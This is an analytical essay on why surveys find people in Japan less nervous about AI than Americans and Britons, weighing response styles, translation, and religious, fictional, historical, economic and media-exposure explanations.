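Each year, the research firm Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services using AI make them nervous and, separately, whether they make them excited. In the latest survey, Ipsos (2026) again treated Japan as a special case in the Asia-Pacific region, unlike either enthusiastic countries such as South Korea or nervous ones such as Australia. The previous year's results (Ipsos, 2025) allow a closer comparison because they include figures for every country on several questions.

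In a similar question at about the same time, Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Interviewers telephoned nationally representative samples in Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany between January and April 2025, according to Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The American figures come from a separate survey that June. The Pew figures below are from Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

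| | Japan | US | Britain | Germany | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos: AI products make me nervous | 29% | 64% | 61% | 46% | 50% | 40% |
| Ipsos: AI products make me excited | 46% | 38% | 37% | 45% | 40% | 69% |
| Ipsos: more benefits than drawbacks | 48% | 42% | 43% | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 28% | 50% | 39% | 29% | 35% | 16% |
| Pew: more excited than concerned | 16% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
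| Pew: equally concerned and excited | 55% | 38% | 46% | 53% | 49% | 61% |

Ipsos' results on nervousness fit the popular claim about Japan better than any of the robot studies did. The Japanese were the least nervous of all 30 nationalities, and Americans were more than twice as likely to be nervous. But the share of Japanese who are nervous has risen, from 23% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and 29% in 2025.

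Pew's results are less striking. Americans and Britons were again clearly more concerned than the Japanese, and the French somewhat more. But Germans and Japanese gave almost identical answers, whereas Ipsos found a 17-point gap between them. In Japan, Ipsos found many more people excited than nervous, while Pew found more people mainly concerned than mainly excited.

The questions may explain this. A person can be untroubled by AI products, such as a translation app, but dislike the idea of AI spreading through daily life. Pew also asked respondents to weigh concern against excitement, and its middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", suits people who feel both strongly as well as people who feel little of either. Ipsos surveyed people online and Pew by telephone, so they also reached somewhat different people.

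Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely cited annual review, uses Ipsos' 2025 data to compare excitement and nervousness about AI, so it does not independently confirm Ipsos' findings. It also lists Japan among the countries where more than 60% of people expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. However, the chart it refers to shows whether people would prioritise scientific progress or regulation, so that figure should not be used as evidence of Japanese optimism.

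The other report, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), is from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about matters such as whether they rely on AI at work. According to Stanford HAI, people in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least employer support for learning about AI. Willingness to rely on AI is a poor measure of whether people think it is dangerous, because someone may distrust a chatbot's arithmetic without thinking the chatbot threatens anybody.

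### Unafraid is not the same as optimistic

*AI Pessimism in Japan*, a March 2026 article by a researcher writing for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, describes the Japanese public as strikingly pessimistic about AI. It draws on Ipsos' 2024 survey, in which few people in Japan expected AI to improve their lives or society, especially compared with people in China. The article does not discuss another result from the same survey, that only 25% of Japanese respondents said AI made them nervous.

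Both descriptions of Japan can be correct, because a person who expects little from AI may also not be very afraid of it. Ipsos called Japan "neither excited nor nervous". In its 2025 survey, the shares of Japanese respondents who felt excited and who felt nervous add up to 75%, so at least a quarter reported neither feeling. In the United States the two shares add up to 102%, so at least a few people reported both.

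Japan's rank in Ipsos' 30-country survey depends on the question. Japan was the least nervous about AI, but ranked 16th for excitement and joint 19th for believing that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. A journalist could portray the Japanese as welcoming AI or as sceptical of it, depending on which result they cited.

Whether Japan's enthusiasm for AI looks low depends on the comparison. Japanese excitement was below the 30-country average of 52% and far below South Korea's 69%, but it was about the same as in Germany and higher than in France, Britain and the United States. The Sasakawa article acknowledges that Japan's pattern resembles that of several Western countries. In Ipsos' data, the Japanese differ from people in those countries mainly in being less nervous about AI.

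The article suggests that a bleak economic outlook, low trust in authorities and little use of AI may explain the pessimism. But low trust can't easily explain both the pessimism and Japan's low nervousness. Ipsos had suggested that distrust of government might account for nervousness in the United States, where 31% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In Japan 32% did, yet people were less than half as likely as Americans to be nervous.

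Japan's low use of AI is a more plausible explanation. In a Japanese government survey conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, 26.7% of people in Japan had used a generative AI service such as ChatGPT, compared with 59.2% in Germany, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China (reported in 小岩井 2026). People who have never used a technology may not feel much about it either way. When 東京都 asked Tokyo residents why they did not use AI, the most common answer was that they had no particular reason. A quarter of all residents expected AI to have no particular effect on their lives or on society.

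If indifference explains much of the calm in Japan, that calm is weak evidence of how the Japanese would judge the danger of extinction. Someone who has never thought about AI would tell Ipsos that it doesn't make them nervous, and so would someone who has considered and rejected the argument that AI could end humanity. An alarming news report might change the first person's answer, but probably not the second's.

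### The middle option and "don't know"

Populations can have different habits of answering survey questions, such as choosing the middle option or "don't know", whatever the topic. These habits, called response styles, can create a gap between two countries' results even when their opinions are the same.

Suppose that a pollster surveys 1,000 people in each of two invented countries, Aland and Beland. In each sample, 600 people are worried about AI and 400 are not. In Aland, 10% of each group avoid taking a side by choosing the middle option or "don't know". In Beland, 40% do. The pollster then gets these results:

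| | Worried | Not worried | Middle or "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aland | 54% | 36% | 10% |
| Beland | 36% | 24% | 40% |

Equal numbers of people are worried in both countries, but worry appears to be 18 points higher in Aland, so newspapers can report that a majority is worried there and only about a third in the other country.

The simplest correction is to leave out everyone who did not take a side. The worried share is then 54 / 90 = 60% in Aland and 36 / 60 = 60% in Beland. But this works only if the people who did not take a side are as likely to be worried as those who did. Suppose most of the worried people in Beland are only slightly worried, and 320 of them choose the middle answer, along with 80 of the people who are not worried. The pollster would record 28% as worried, 32% as not worried and 40% in the middle. Leaving out the middle gives 28 / 60, or 47%, so a false gap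 of 13 points remains.

People in Japan seem more inclined than Westerners to avoid taking a side, at least in online surveys. When Ipsos asked whether AI products made them nervous, 17% of Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, compared with 8% of Americans, Germans and French people and 10% of Britons. In Japan, 14% also took no side on whether companies should have to disclose when their products use AI, though hardly anyone has reason to oppose this. That was the highest share in any of the 30 countries, and Japan's 66% agreement was the lowest.

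The habit of taking no side cannot explain the difference in nervousness between Japan and the United States. Among people who took a side, 35% were nervous in Japan, 50% in Germany, 54% in France, 68% in Britain and 70% in the United States. Even if every undecided Japanese respondent were nervous, Japan's share would be 46% of all respondents, still 18 points below the American share. It would equal Germany's share, so the undecided could in principle account for the whole gap between Japan and Germany.

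Some people may also be reluctant to agree with any statement, and say "disagree" when they are unsure. This should lower both the share who say they are nervous and the share who say they are excited, so one way to correct for it is to subtract the excited share from the nervous share. The result is −17 points in Japan, +1 in Germany, +10 in France, +24 in Britain and +26 in the United States. Japan still stands out, although the result doesn't show whether people feel both emotions or neither.

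In Pew's survey, more than half of people in Japan said they were "equally concerned and excited" about AI. Interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer to this question, and only 1% of people in Japan gave it or refused to answer. When Pew did offer "not sure", in a question about trust in one's own country to regulate AI, 21% of people in Japan chose it, compared with between 8% and 13% in the four Western countries. Germans chose the middle answer on concern almost as often as the Japanese did, so this tendency is not unique to Japan.

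Another way to correct for response style is to have people rate an invented person on the same scale they use for themselves. Respondents might read about a man who thinks about the dangers of AI every week but sleeps well, and say how worried he is. If most Americans call him "very worried" and most Japanese call him "somewhat worried", the labels mean different things in the two countries, and researchers can adjust the other answers to match. They can also remove the middle option for a random half of each sample to see how much of the gap between countries depends on it.

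### Singers, shops and weapons

People in Japan are not calmer about every use of AI. In June 2021, a University of Tokyo team and its colleagues surveyed just over 1,000 people each in Japan, the United States and Germany, matching each sample to the population by age, sex and region. Respondents read four short stories about a researcher who is unsure whether to continue a project. The stories covered AI that recreates the voice of a famous dead singer, AI that serves shoppers, autonomous weapons, and crime prediction.

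After each story, people used three seven-point scales to rate how ethically right or wrong the project was, how well it fitted with tradition, and whether existing laws were good enough to deal with it. The team had reduced these from an earlier 13-question scale, which it developed using only Japanese and American respondents. In that work, Japanese respondents were more uneasy than Americans, particularly about weapons.

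The new survey confirmed the result for weapons, where the Japanese were more concerned than Americans and Germans on all three scales. The Japanese were less concerned than the other two groups about the singer, both ethically and in relation to tradition. Kavli IPMU (2022), one of the institutes involved, reported that Germans had the most ethical concerns about AI in shops and that the Japanese were the most likely to find the law inadequate. Its press release contradicts itself on the fourth story, about using AI against crime. It first describes the Japanese as the most concerned, and later the Americans.

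A preference for middle answers probably affected the result for the singer. Most Japanese respondents chose the middle of the scale on that question, while the American and German answers were spread fairly evenly. Such a preference would pull the Japanese average towards 4 and make strong concern look rarer. It should have had the same effect on the question about weapons, but the Japanese average there was still the highest. Japanese respondents evidently didn't always favour the middle, since their most common answer to the question about laws was 7, the strongest concern possible.

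Only this comparison had people consider a machine that kills on its own, and it goes against the idea that the Japanese are unafraid of intelligent machines. But people can call a project unethical without being afraid of it. Many Japanese people may object to the weapon more than to the AI inside it, and might have judged a new kind of bomb just as harshly. The survey also took place more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

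### Translating "nervous"

Even if people in two countries answer in the same style, translation may change the question they are answering. The English word "nervous" has several possible Japanese translations, including *fuan* (unease about what might happen), *shinpai* (worry) and *kinchō* (the tension people feel before an exam or a speech). Far more people would probably say that AI causes them *fuan* than *kinchō*. A Japanese poll on extinction would involve similar choices, since a phrase meaning the death of every human is stronger than one meaning a crisis for humanity.

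Researchers usually check for such problems with back-translation. One person translates the questions into the second language, another translates them back without seeing the original, and the team compares the two English versions. This catches outright mistakes but can miss small differences in meaning. If the first translator rendered "nervous" as *kinchō*, the second could correctly translate it back as "nervous", and the team would see no problem.

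Researchers can check a translated questionnaire statistically when many of its items are supposed to measure the same attitude. If the translation works, people who agree with one negative statement should tend to agree with the others, as they do in the original language. *GAAIS-J* (2025) tested a Japanese version of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale this way on 3,689 people in March 2025. The English original has 20 statements and gives separate scores for positive and negative attitudes.

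The Japanese answers formed the same two groups, except that agreement with "organizations use AI unethically" was barely related to the other negative attitudes. Its loading was 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers removed the statement. They suggest that it measures distrust of institutions more than attitudes to AI, and that the Japanese may think about such trust differently from English speakers. They also write that public trust in institutions tends to be higher in Japan. The Sasakawa article argues the opposite, and the surveys support it on AI, as only 32% of Ipsos' Japanese respondents trusted their government to regulate AI.

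The English scale also includes a statement that AI might take control of people, which is closer to existential threat than anything Ipsos or Pew asked. However, the statement is meant to count toward a combined score, and the study had no Western sample for comparison. To compare average scores between countries, researchers would also have to show that people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers in both languages. Otherwise, a half-point difference could arise just because one word sounds harsher in Japanese.

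The study also shows that online polls in Japan need to check whether respondents are paying attention. The researchers had to exclude a third of their 5,575 responses because the respondents failed questions designed to test this. Tanibe's survey company screened out inattentive respondents in the same way. Without such checks, two countries could appear to differ only because respondents in one were less attentive.

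### Is it Japan, East Asia or neither?

If low fear of AI were an East Asian trait, South Korea and China should resemble Japan. South Korea does resemble Japan in its low level of worry. Its people were among the least nervous in Ipsos' 2025 survey, at 40%, and the least concerned of all 25 countries in Pew's, at 16%. The Japanese were calmer than South Koreans in the Ipsos survey but not in Pew's, so there is no good reason to regard Japan as the extreme case.

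Japan and South Korea differ much more in what they hope for from AI. Two-thirds of South Koreans, but fewer than half of the Japanese, thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. When Ipsos asked about nervousness, only 4% of South Koreans avoided taking a side, fewer than in any of the four Western countries, so an East Asian habit of answering can't explain Japan's 17%.

China differs from Japan even more. In Ipsos' 2026 survey, 83% of people in China were excited about AI, and in the 2025 data that Ipsos supplied to Stanford, fewer than half were nervous about it. These figures call for some caution because people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, and online samples in such surveys tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers in less wealthy countries. Still, people in China seem calm and hopeful about AI, while people in Japan are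 calm but not especially hopeful.

Nervousness about AI varies widely within both Asia and the West. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 65% of people in India said AI made them nervous, slightly more than in the United States, as did 58% in both Thailand and Singapore and 40% in South Korea. Among Western countries, the share ranged from 40% in Poland to 67% in Australia. Ipsos contrasts English-speaking countries, where far more people are nervous than excited, with continental Europe, where nervousness is lower.

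That divide is clearer than the one between Japan and the West, but it also depends on the question. In Ipsos' survey, 44% of Italians were nervous about AI, a smaller share than in Germany. In Pew's, half of Italians were more concerned than excited, which tied Italy with the United States as the most concerned of the 25 countries.

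## Explanations offered for the difference

Writers have explained the difference between Japan and the West by religion, fiction, history, economics and exposure to warnings. Most have tried to explain why the Japanese love robots and Westerners fear them, but researchers have found two narrower differences. Americans are more put off than the Japanese by robots that look very human or seem to have feelings, and Americans and Britons are much more nervous than the Japanese about products that use AI. An explanation may fit one of these differences and not the other. Neither concerns human extinction, so it also matters whether an explanation gives people any reason to think extinction more or less likely.

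### Spirits in rocks and tools

The religious explanation is probably the most popular. In Ito's version, Japan's native Shinto religion holds that spirits live in everything, including rocks, tools and homes, and that humans are not particularly special. Christianity and Judaism teach that God made humans in his own image and gave them authority over other creatures. On this account, a thinking machine threatens Westerners' sense that humans are special, while Japanese people see it as one more thing with a spirit.

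Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, wrote in *Spiritual robots* (2006) that robots fit into Japan's natural world "as easily as any other object". Naho Kitano's *‘Rinri’* points to Japanese ethics as well as animism, the belief that objects have souls. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) offer a psychological explanation, which is that people favour their own group, and a sharp line between humans and everything else puts machines outside that group. Clever machines then threaten people's sense of being unique as well as their jobs.

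If this is right, the Japanese should be more inclined than Westerners to treat objects as alive, and people who do so more should be kinder to robots. Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, tested both predictions on 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese. After seeing pictures of three humanoid robots, participants read 13 descriptions of people mistreating a robot, such as firing a pellet gun at one, and rated how acceptable each was on a seven-point scale. The Japanese participants objected more strongly than the Americans, by about half a standard deviation.

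The Japanese participants were no more likely than the Americans to treat objects as alive. The researchers had left out questions about divinity in nature because they fitted Shinto so closely, and this may have hidden a real difference. But the religious explanation is supposed to apply to manufactured things such as tools and robots, and the remaining questions covered those. In Japan, people who treated objects as alive cared more about robots. In the United States they cared slightly less, so treating objects as alive can't by itself make people care about robots.

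The study gives more support to the idea that Westerners draw a line between humans and things. Americans were more likely to place humans at the centre of the world, and those who did so most strongly cared least about robots. Ikari and colleagues call this the main driver of the gap between the countries, but their results suggest that it explains only a small part. Judging from their test statistics, Americans scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher on human-centredness, and each standard deviation went with 0.22 standard deviations less care for robots among Americans. Multiplying the two gives about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the total gap of 0.54. In Japan the link was much weaker, and the paper is inconsistent about its direction. Belief in God and the supernatural mattered very little in either country once the researchers accounted for these values.

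The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット*, criticises the theory of "techno-animism", according to which the Japanese recognise souls in artificial objects and seek a close relationship with them. People can recognise souls in objects without seeking such a relationship. In medieval Japanese tales, old household tools come to life, and those that people have thrown away return for revenge. People who care about robots may also fear them, because a being with a spirit can take offence. Someone who readily sees minds in machines should, if anything, find it easier to imagine an AI system with goals of its own, which is a step in the argument that AI could end humanity.

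Two of Japan's best-known roboticists, Hiroshi Ishiguro and Masahiro Mori, have dismissed the connection with Shinto in interviews, although Mori draws on Buddhism. Matsuzaki (2010) accepts that Buddhist and Shinto thought treats humans and other things as equals, but argues that in practice people have used human-centred values to justify dominating nature and technology.

The pattern across countries doesn't fit the religious explanation well either. Among the Western countries in Ipsos' 2025 survey, heavily Catholic Poland was the least nervous about AI, and much less religious Australia was the most nervous. South Korea was as calm as Poland, although about a quarter of its people are Christian and hardly anyone there practises Shinto. Britain, France, Germany and Poland differ widely in how nervous they are, even though they all have a Christian past. This makes it hard to explain the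 pattern by arguing that Christianity continues to shape a culture long after people stop going to church.

### Playing God

Kaplan offers a different explanation, though writers often merge it with the one about spirits. As Syrdal and colleagues summarise it, people in the West define themselves partly through the technology they create, so making an artificial person breaks a taboo. In stories such as *Frankenstein*, the maker is punished for trying. In Japan, robots have no such special position, and the ordinary rules of good conduct apply to making and using them. In Worldcrunch, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a specialist in social robotics, states the taboo more bluntly, comparing building a humanlike robot to trying to play God.

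This could explain why very humanlike robots put Americans off more than simple ones do. It also fits the finding that British people objected to robots taking on tasks that need empathy or judgement, while Japanese people were more concerned about crime and war. Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn's *The Frankenstein syndrome questionnaire* found that attitudes to humanoid robots were linked in a more structured way among Western participants than among Japanese ones. We would expect this if Westerners shared a familiar story about robots, but differences in translation or answering habits could also produce it.

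However, when Nomura and colleagues asked British and Japanese people whether developing humanoid robots was blasphemous or forbidden, an almost direct measure of the taboo, the two groups did not differ. Syrdal and colleagues also found that the Japanese were more likely than the British to raise emotional and social harms, a result they consider at odds with Kaplan's thesis. AI systems such as ChatGPT have no faces or bodies, so a taboo on artificial people explains little about attitudes toward them unless it also covers artificial minds.

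### Playing fair with a machine

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) observed how people treated an AI system when money was at stake, whereas surveys about mistreated robots record what people say. They recruited 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment.

Some participants played a trust game, in which the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If the first player chooses trust, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Other participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. All participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI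 system, and participants earned real money for their points.

| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with AI | US, with a human | US, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In the trust game, Americans were less than half as likely to repay a machine's trust as a person's. People who took advantage of a cooperative AI system felt more guilt afterwards in Japan than in the United States, averaging 2.5 and 0.7 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6.

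The Japanese may still exploit machines a little. They repaid an AI system's trust 10 percentage points less often than a human's, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed in Japan. The difference between the countries is clear in the trust game but could be due to chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karpus and colleagues also found no systematic difference by religiosity, so the result does not support a simple link with religious belief. They suggest that the Japanese may be more concerned about their reputation, or more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's winnings.

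The experiment also shows why treating machines well is poor evidence of confidence in them. Among second players in the trust game, 70% of the Japanese expected the AI system to cooperate, compared with 83% of Americans. The Japanese still treated it more fairly. Participants also had no reason to fear the system, because the most they could lose was a small bonus.

Japanese and American people also seem to judge a robot's conduct in similar ways. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared how people in the two countries assigned blame when a robot or a human had to decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several, and found parallel judgements. If the Japanese had a fundamentally different idea of what a robot is, we might expect these judgements to differ.

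### Astro Boy and the Terminator

According to *Philosophy Now*, the Terminator reveals Western fears of thinking machines and Astro Boy reveals Japanese hopes. Astro Boy is a heroic robot child whom the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka created in the early 1950s. Doraemon, another Japanese favourite, is a robot cat from the future who helps a schoolboy. Western stories about artificial beings include *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers kill all but one human.

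Fiction can explain the difference in public attitudes only if people get their ideas about machines from it, Japanese stories portray machines as friendlier than Western stories do, and friendly portrayals make people less afraid.

In a survey by Syrdal and colleagues, 87% of the British and 80% of the Japanese who answered said their impressions of humanoid robots came from fiction, alone or together with factual sources.

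The stories may differ less than the famous examples suggest. *R.U.R.* played in Tokyo in 1924, according to Jennifer Robertson's *No Place for Robots*, and Japanese science fiction has its own evil robots, although Worldcrunch asserts that the thought of a robot strong enough to start killing people "has never crossed anyone's mind" in Japan. Buljan's *The Uncanny and the Robot in the Astro Boy Episode “Franken”* examines an episode of *Astro Boy* that borrows its horror from *Frankenstein*. In the "Future" volume of Tezuka's series *Phoenix*, from the late 1960s, the computers that govern humanity's last cities quarrel and start a nuclear war that destroys all the cities.

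Ito recalls *Neon Genesis Evangelion* as a show that made children dream of becoming bionic superheroes, though its plot includes a disaster that kills half of humanity. Two Japanese films are weaker counterexamples than critics assume. *Akira* is about psychic powers that get out of control, not a machine. *Ghost in the Shell* features a computer program that becomes conscious, but the program wants to merge with the heroine and does not plan to exterminate anyone.

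Western fiction also has both friendly and threatening robots. Ito himself mentions R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*, and Geraci finds that Western science fiction presents robots as a source of both salvation and wrath. Japanese stories may still be friendlier on average, as Reactor argues for manga and anime. Establishing that would require comparing large samples of both, because a few examples can be chosen to support either conclusion.

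The weakest part of the argument from fiction is the claim that stories shape attitudes. Japanese participants in the survey by Syrdal and colleagues were more likely than British ones to rely on fiction alone (68% against 57%), but were also more likely to mention something negative about humanoid robots. Attitudes may also shape stories, since publishers and studios make more of what sells. The reception of *R.U.R.*, a play about the extermination of humanity, suggests this. Robertson writes that the play sparked a fascination with robots in Japan, and that the dominant view of them there has been very positive ever since.

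Fiction could affect answers about extinction more directly than religion could. A person who has never considered the question may think of *The Terminator* when a pollster asks it. However, Japanese people have seen the film too, so it may not explain why their answers differ from those of people in the West.

### Masters who fear their servants

Ito offers a historical explanation alongside the religious one. Slaveholders have always feared revolt, and he suggests that societies that practised slavery on an industrial scale, which Japan never did, have transferred this fear to robots. He points to a colonial American debate about whether converting slaves to Christianity would make them easier or harder to control. He sees something similar in powerful Westerners who warn that robots could rule us while racing to build them and funding research on how to control them.

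*R.U.R.* fits this account, since its robots are workers who rebel against exploitation. But Čapek was Czech, and his country never had slave plantations. The word "robot" comes from the Czech word for the forced labour of serfs. Japan also used forced labour, including hundreds of thousands of Koreans during the Second World War. Ito acknowledges that Japan had something like slavery, so his argument depends on the difference in scale.

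If the scale of a country's slavery explains its fear of robots, Americans should fear robots more than other Westerners do. But in the seven-country study by Bartneck and colleagues, Americans were less negative than Germans about robots' influence on society. Americans are more nervous than Germans about AI, but Australians are slightly more nervous than Americans, and Australia never had slavery on anything like the American scale. The experiment by Karpus and colleagues is inconclusive on this question. Americans' lack of guilt about exploiting a machine resembles a slaveholder's attitude, but people who feared a machine's revenge might treat it more carefully.

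Even if Ito is right, he is explaining a different fear from the one Hawking and others have expressed. Slaves revolt because their masters mistreat them, so kinder masters would have less to fear. The argument that AI could end humanity doesn't depend on machines resenting how they are treated, so treating them well wouldn't protect people.

### Robots for an ageing country

Japan's population is old and shrinking, and its factories have used robots for decades. When Miyanaga wrote *Popularity of Robots in Japan*, the country had about 70% of the world's robots, and most Japanese sociologists attributed their acceptance to working conditions. According to the economic explanation, people welcome robots that do work nobody else is available to do, but feel threatened by robots that replace someone. This explanation is sometimes combined with the claim that familiarity reduces fear. Blair,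 for instance, compares fear of robots to a child's phobia, which gradual contact with the feared object can cure.

Studies have given the familiarity claim little support. Ikari and colleagues found that Japanese and American people had about the same exposure to robots and to stories about them. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan and South Korea have more contact with robots than Westerners do but see them less positively, perhaps because they know how little robots can do. Contact can even increase anxiety. Yam and colleagues report that people who work with robots, or merely read about robots in businesses, feel less secure in their jobs.

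The need for labour is a more promising explanation. In Futurium's *Robots must not be allowed to replace humans*, the researcher Appel says that European countries with older populations accept service robots rather well, possibly because people there are already aware of the shortage of carers. South Korea, which is ageing fast and uses many industrial robots, is also relatively calm about AI. Italy fits this explanation less well, because it has one of the oldest populations in the world but tied with the United States as the most concerned country in Pew's survey.

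The worries listed by Takanishi, a roboticist at Waseda University in Tokyo, are also practical. They include machines that are too difficult for elderly people to operate and too expensive for anyone but the wealthy. People who see robots mainly as a scarce form of help might well worry about such things.

A labour shortage makes it less harmful for a machine to take a job, but it doesn't make an uncontrollable machine less likely. It could even increase that danger by encouraging a country to hand important work over to AI quickly. The shortage can therefore explain lower worry about jobs, and perhaps a better mood about AI in general. It could affect answers about extinction only through that mood, just as Americans' general unease about AI may make them more worried about extinction.

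### The promotion of a robot nation

The Japanese government has promoted robots as a remedy for economic and social problems. In *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010), the anthropologist Robertson describes Innovation 25, a government plan that earmarked $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Its supporters expected the robot industry to pull Japan out of recession and help preserve the traditional extended family. Robertson and Yuji Sone, who studies robots in performance, both argue that "robot-loving Japan" is partly a product of policy and marketing.

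*Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014) gives the best example, the 2005 world exposition in Aichi. Visitors saw about a hundred kinds of robots cleaning, giving directions and looking after children, at a time when the economy ministry wanted "partner robots" to become a major industry. Robotics organisations wrote safety rules for the event so that no accident would put the public off robots. At the entrance to the robot pavilion stood mechanical dolls from the Edo period (1600–1867), which the organisers presented as ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity until people revived them in the 1960s to counter the charge that Japan's technology came from abroad.

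She also notes that popular Japanese pictures of the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. This is a problem for the religious explanation, because Shinto and Buddhism were hardly weaker then than they are now. The pictures don't necessarily contradict Robertson's view that the Japanese have mostly seen robots positively since the 1920s, since people can admire robots and still fear foreign ones. But if Robertson is right about the 1920s, official promotion can't have created the friendly attitude from nothing.

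Ikari and colleagues rightly object that Japanese policy can't explain why human-centred Americans care less about robots, but nobody offers it as an explanation of American attitudes. The promotion of robots mainly explains why so many people, including the Japanese, believe that Japan loves robots, even though most comparisons find small or inconsistent differences. It is a weaker explanation of why the Japanese are calm about AI, because the campaigns Robertson and Šabanović describe were about physical robots.

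### Warnings in English

Most of the famous warnings about AI and extinction were in English. Ito says that the fears of powerful people in the West drive the public narrative. People who followed the debate in English may have heard more reasons to worry than people who read only Japanese.

If English-language media explain the difference, English-speaking countries should stand out from the rest of the West, and in Ipsos' surveys they do. India and Singapore, where English is widely used in public life, also fit the pattern. But people in Thailand are as nervous as people in Singapore, although Thailand has no comparable English-language media.

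English-speaking countries have more in common than these warnings, so the pattern does not prove that the warnings caused it. Other results count against that explanation. When Monmouth polled Americans in 2015, those who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried that it could threaten human existence than those who had heard nothing. The French were less nervous than Americans about AI products in 2025. But in Public First's 2026 poll, they were almost exactly as likely as Americans to see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, even though this question was much closer to the subject of the warnings. Language was probably less of a barrier by then, since news sites in France, South Korea, China and Turkey were covering American polls and Musk's latest remarks.

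Counting newspaper articles would be a better test. Researchers could compare how often Japanese and British newspapers reported Hawking's interview in 2014, the open letter in 2015, the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023 and Coxon's resignation in 2026, and whether they treated the danger as serious. None of the studies described here includes such a count, so they can't show whether Japanese readers heard less about the danger. The explanation would also be weaker if prominent Japanese experts had issued their own warnings, because the public would then not have depended on translated ones.

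People in Japan may worry less about AI because they use it less. By early 2025 they were much less likely than Americans or Germans to have used a service such as ChatGPT, and in 2023 the Americans who used AI most were the most worried about extinction. But China had the highest use of the four countries in the 2025 comparison, and its people are less nervous about AI than Americans are. In Tokyo, young people use AI far more than the elderly do but are no more likely to call it uncontrollable.

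### Which explanations fit best

Limited exposure to AI and to the debate about it fits the evidence on nervousness slightly better than the other explanations do. It is the only explanation that predicts the gap between English-speaking countries and continental Europe, and it applies to AI as well as robots. Its main weakness is the lack of direct evidence about what Japanese people have read and heard. The economic explanation comes second. It fits both Japan and South Korea, but not Italy, and it concerns jobs more than survival.

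Religion ranks third. Belief in spirits in objects explains little, since the Japanese were no more inclined than Americans to treat objects as alive, but a Western tendency to put humans at the centre may explain a small part of the difference in how people treat robots. That tendency and Kaplan's idea of a taboo are the best candidates for explaining discomfort with very humanlike robots, which exposure and economics hardly address. Fiction ranks below religion because both countries have stories about friendly machines and murderous ones, and nobody has shown that the stories came before the attitudes. Ito's argument about slavery ranks last. It is an interesting idea about the origins of robot stories, but it implies that Americans should fear robots more than Germans do, and the seven-country study suggests the opposite.

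These explanations also lead to different predictions. If the Japanese are calm because of centuries of Shinto and Buddhism, they should stay calm as AI becomes part of daily life, but if they are calm because they have heard little about AI and seldom used it, they should grow more worried. Nervousness about AI products in Japan has risen slightly since 2023, as the exposure explanation predicts.
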